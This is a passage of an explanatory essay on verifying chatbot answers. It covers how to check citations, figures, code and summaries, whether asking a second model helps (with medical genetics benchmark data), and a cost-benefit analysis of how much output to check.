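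Legal economists ask in such disputes who could have prevented the loss with the least effort. For an invented court case, this is clearly the lawyer, who can search for the case name in a legal database in a minute. When a patient describes a headache but leaves out a stiff neck, it is more likely to be the developer, because the patient doesn't know the stiff neck matters and the developer could have made the chatbot ask. The duty to check therefore suits professionals with access to sources much better than it suits the general public.

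The terms give every user the same duty to check every answer, and nobody could fulfil it completely without giving up most of the time the chatbot saves. This duty protects the company contractually, but practical advice needs to be more selective about which answers to check and what kind of check suits each one.

### Matching the check to the error

Errors in court filings showed that a citation needs two checks. The reader first searches for the title or case name to see whether the source exists, then reads the relevant passage to see whether it supports the claim.

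For a figure, the reader should redo the calculation and trace the numbers that went into it. Gemini's count of small-boat arrivals would have passed the first check but not the second. In other cases the calculation itself is wrong. One question in a 2026 test of medical genetics was about a woman whose mother carried the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease that mainly affects boys. The woman had a one-in-two chance of being a carrier herself, but she had three healthy sons. If she is a carrier, each son has a one-in-two chance of being healthy, so three healthy sons have a probability of 1/8. If she isn't, healthy sons are almost certain. On those facts alone, her chance of being a carrier is

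$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{8}}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

Five of the models' ten answers to this question were wrong. Anyone who knows the method can find the mistake in a few lines without looking anything up, but other readers would struggle to start.

Code is easier to check than most text because it can be run. Tests should include unusual inputs and should not all come from the model that wrote the program, since a faulty program can pass simple tests, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A test can reveal faults only in the cases it covers.

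A reader has to check a summary for both additions and omissions. Looking up each of its statements in the source reveals additions, such as the eight zucchini that InstructGPT put on a shopping list. Omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to go through the source and look for what the summary left out. When a model reorganizes data, software can do part of the comparison. A spreadsheet formula would have shown that four chatbots had replaced the examiner's ratings in the endocrinology exam.

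Some errors occur because the user's question left out a symptom, a date or the country whose law applies. In these cases, asking the chatbot what information it needs or which assumptions it has made helps more than looking up the answer.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a rule for students at Lehigh University. They check every reference that a general chatbot produces from memory, and a 25% sample of the facts that a tool extracts from a paper it has been given. The course did not test whether this rule catches enough errors. Students reported much more confidence in detecting hallucinations afterwards, but this does not show that they became better at it.

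If every check is reliable, applying the 25% rule to 100 extracted facts gives a 25% chance of finding an error when there is only one. The chance of finding at least one is 69% when there are four errors and 95% when there are ten. The rule therefore usually reveals a batch with many errors but is likely to miss a single mistake, so it would not be enough for a table of drug doses.

### Asking again, or asking another model

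Many users check a chatbot's answer by asking again or by trying another chatbot. A second answer is only useful evidence if it would probably differ when the first is wrong. Instruction tuning makes a model's answers less varied, so it is more likely to repeat a mistake. Different models are also more likely to make the same mistake if they learned from some of the same text.

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested models from five companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 multiple-choice questions in both English and Turkish. Of the 1,000 answers, 23 were wrong. The errors fell on 12 questions, and on all five questions with more than one error, every wrong answer was the same option. For example, the models that misidentified the smallest human chromosome chose 22, as older textbooks would suggest,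 but the answer is 21. The researchers conclude that a second model may offer limited protection on such questions, though they call this part of their analysis exploratory.

Some of this agreement is between one model's answers in two languages rather than between different models. The published counts imply that ten of the 23 errors came from a model missing the same question in both languages, so the three questions with two errors each may involve only one model each. The two questions with five errors each, the carrier calculation and the chromosome, are stronger evidence because at least three of the five models must have made the same mistake on each.

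The same counts allow a rough comparison of the two ways to ask again:

| Second answer | Repeated the error |
|---|---|
| Same model, other language | 43% (10 of 23) |
| Different model, either language | 20% (36 of 184 comparisons) |

By this estimate, another model would have contradicted about four in five of the errors. The researchers' warning might suggest a lower share, but it was about the hardest questions. When two different models agreed, their answer was wrong about 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a single model. Agreement therefore made an answer more trustworthy, but far less so than if the models' errors had been unrelated, in which case both would have been wrong only about 0.05% of the time. These percentages are based on few errors, all from multiple-choice questions in one field, and could easily be quite different elsewhere.

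A second model is most useful for quickly deciding what to look up. In this test, two models would have disagreed on about 4% of the answers. In each case one of them was right, but the user would still have needed a textbook to find out which. Agreement between models is weakest as evidence when a mistake is common in the training text, such as an outdated fact, so it can't replace a source for anything important.

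### How much to check

Checking has costs of its own, because a checker takes time and also rejects some right answers. Suppose a person checks 1,000 answers, catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. These are invented figures, chosen to show how the result depends on the model's error rate:

| | 5% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 10 |
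| Wrong answers caught | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 4 |
| Right answers rejected | 95 | 99 |
| Share of rejected answers that were wrong | 24% | 6% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 2.3% | 0.4% |

In both cases, checking removes more than half of the errors. But with the better model, the person does the same amount of work to catch 6 errors instead of 30, and loses 99 right answers. That is about 17 right answers lost for every error caught, compared with about three for the weaker model.

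Whether this is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong answers the checker catches, and $f$ the share of right answers the checker rejects. If a check costs $c$, a lost right answer costs $R$ and acting on a wrong answer costs $L$, then checking pays when

$$e\,s\,L > c + (1-e)\,f\,R.$$

Suppose a check takes one minute and replacing a lost answer takes five. At a 5% error rate, checking everything is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than losing about 49 minutes. At 1%, the threshold rises to about four hours. Few mistakes in a brainstorming list or a draft birthday message do that much harm. A wrong dose or an invented case in a court filing can do far more, so it makes sense to check every dose and every cited case, even with a very accurate model.

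Sampling suits large batches of similar output, when users need to know whether the process works well enough. If a reliable check of 100 random answers finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because at a 3% rate only about 5% of such samples would be free of errors. The American Bar Association's contracts example follows this logic. But the sample doesn't identify which of the remaining answers are wrong. In a batch of 1,000 with a 5% error rate, checking 100 answers leaves about 45 errors among the other 900. Users also have to repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the type of document changes.

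Most everyday uses mix trivial and serious claims, and in those cases it is best to check only the claims that would do harm if they were wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers contain a dose, a deadline or a payment. Checking those 50 against a reliable source takes a twentieth as many lookups as checking everything. At a 5% error rate, the user would find two or three serious errors and miss about 47 minor ones. But the user has to recognize which claims are serious, and a deadline in the middle of a friendly email is easy to overlook.

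A person can recover the right answers that a checker rejects by looking up every rejected answer. In the 1% case, this means looking up 105 answers instead of all 1,000, and it restores the 99 that were right. The four errors that the checker accepted would remain, so this works for output where a few mistakes are tolerable. The calculation assumes that the checker always catches 60% of the errors. Someone who has read hundreds of correct answers in a row may well catch fewer, and then a more accurate model would leave more errors than the table shows.
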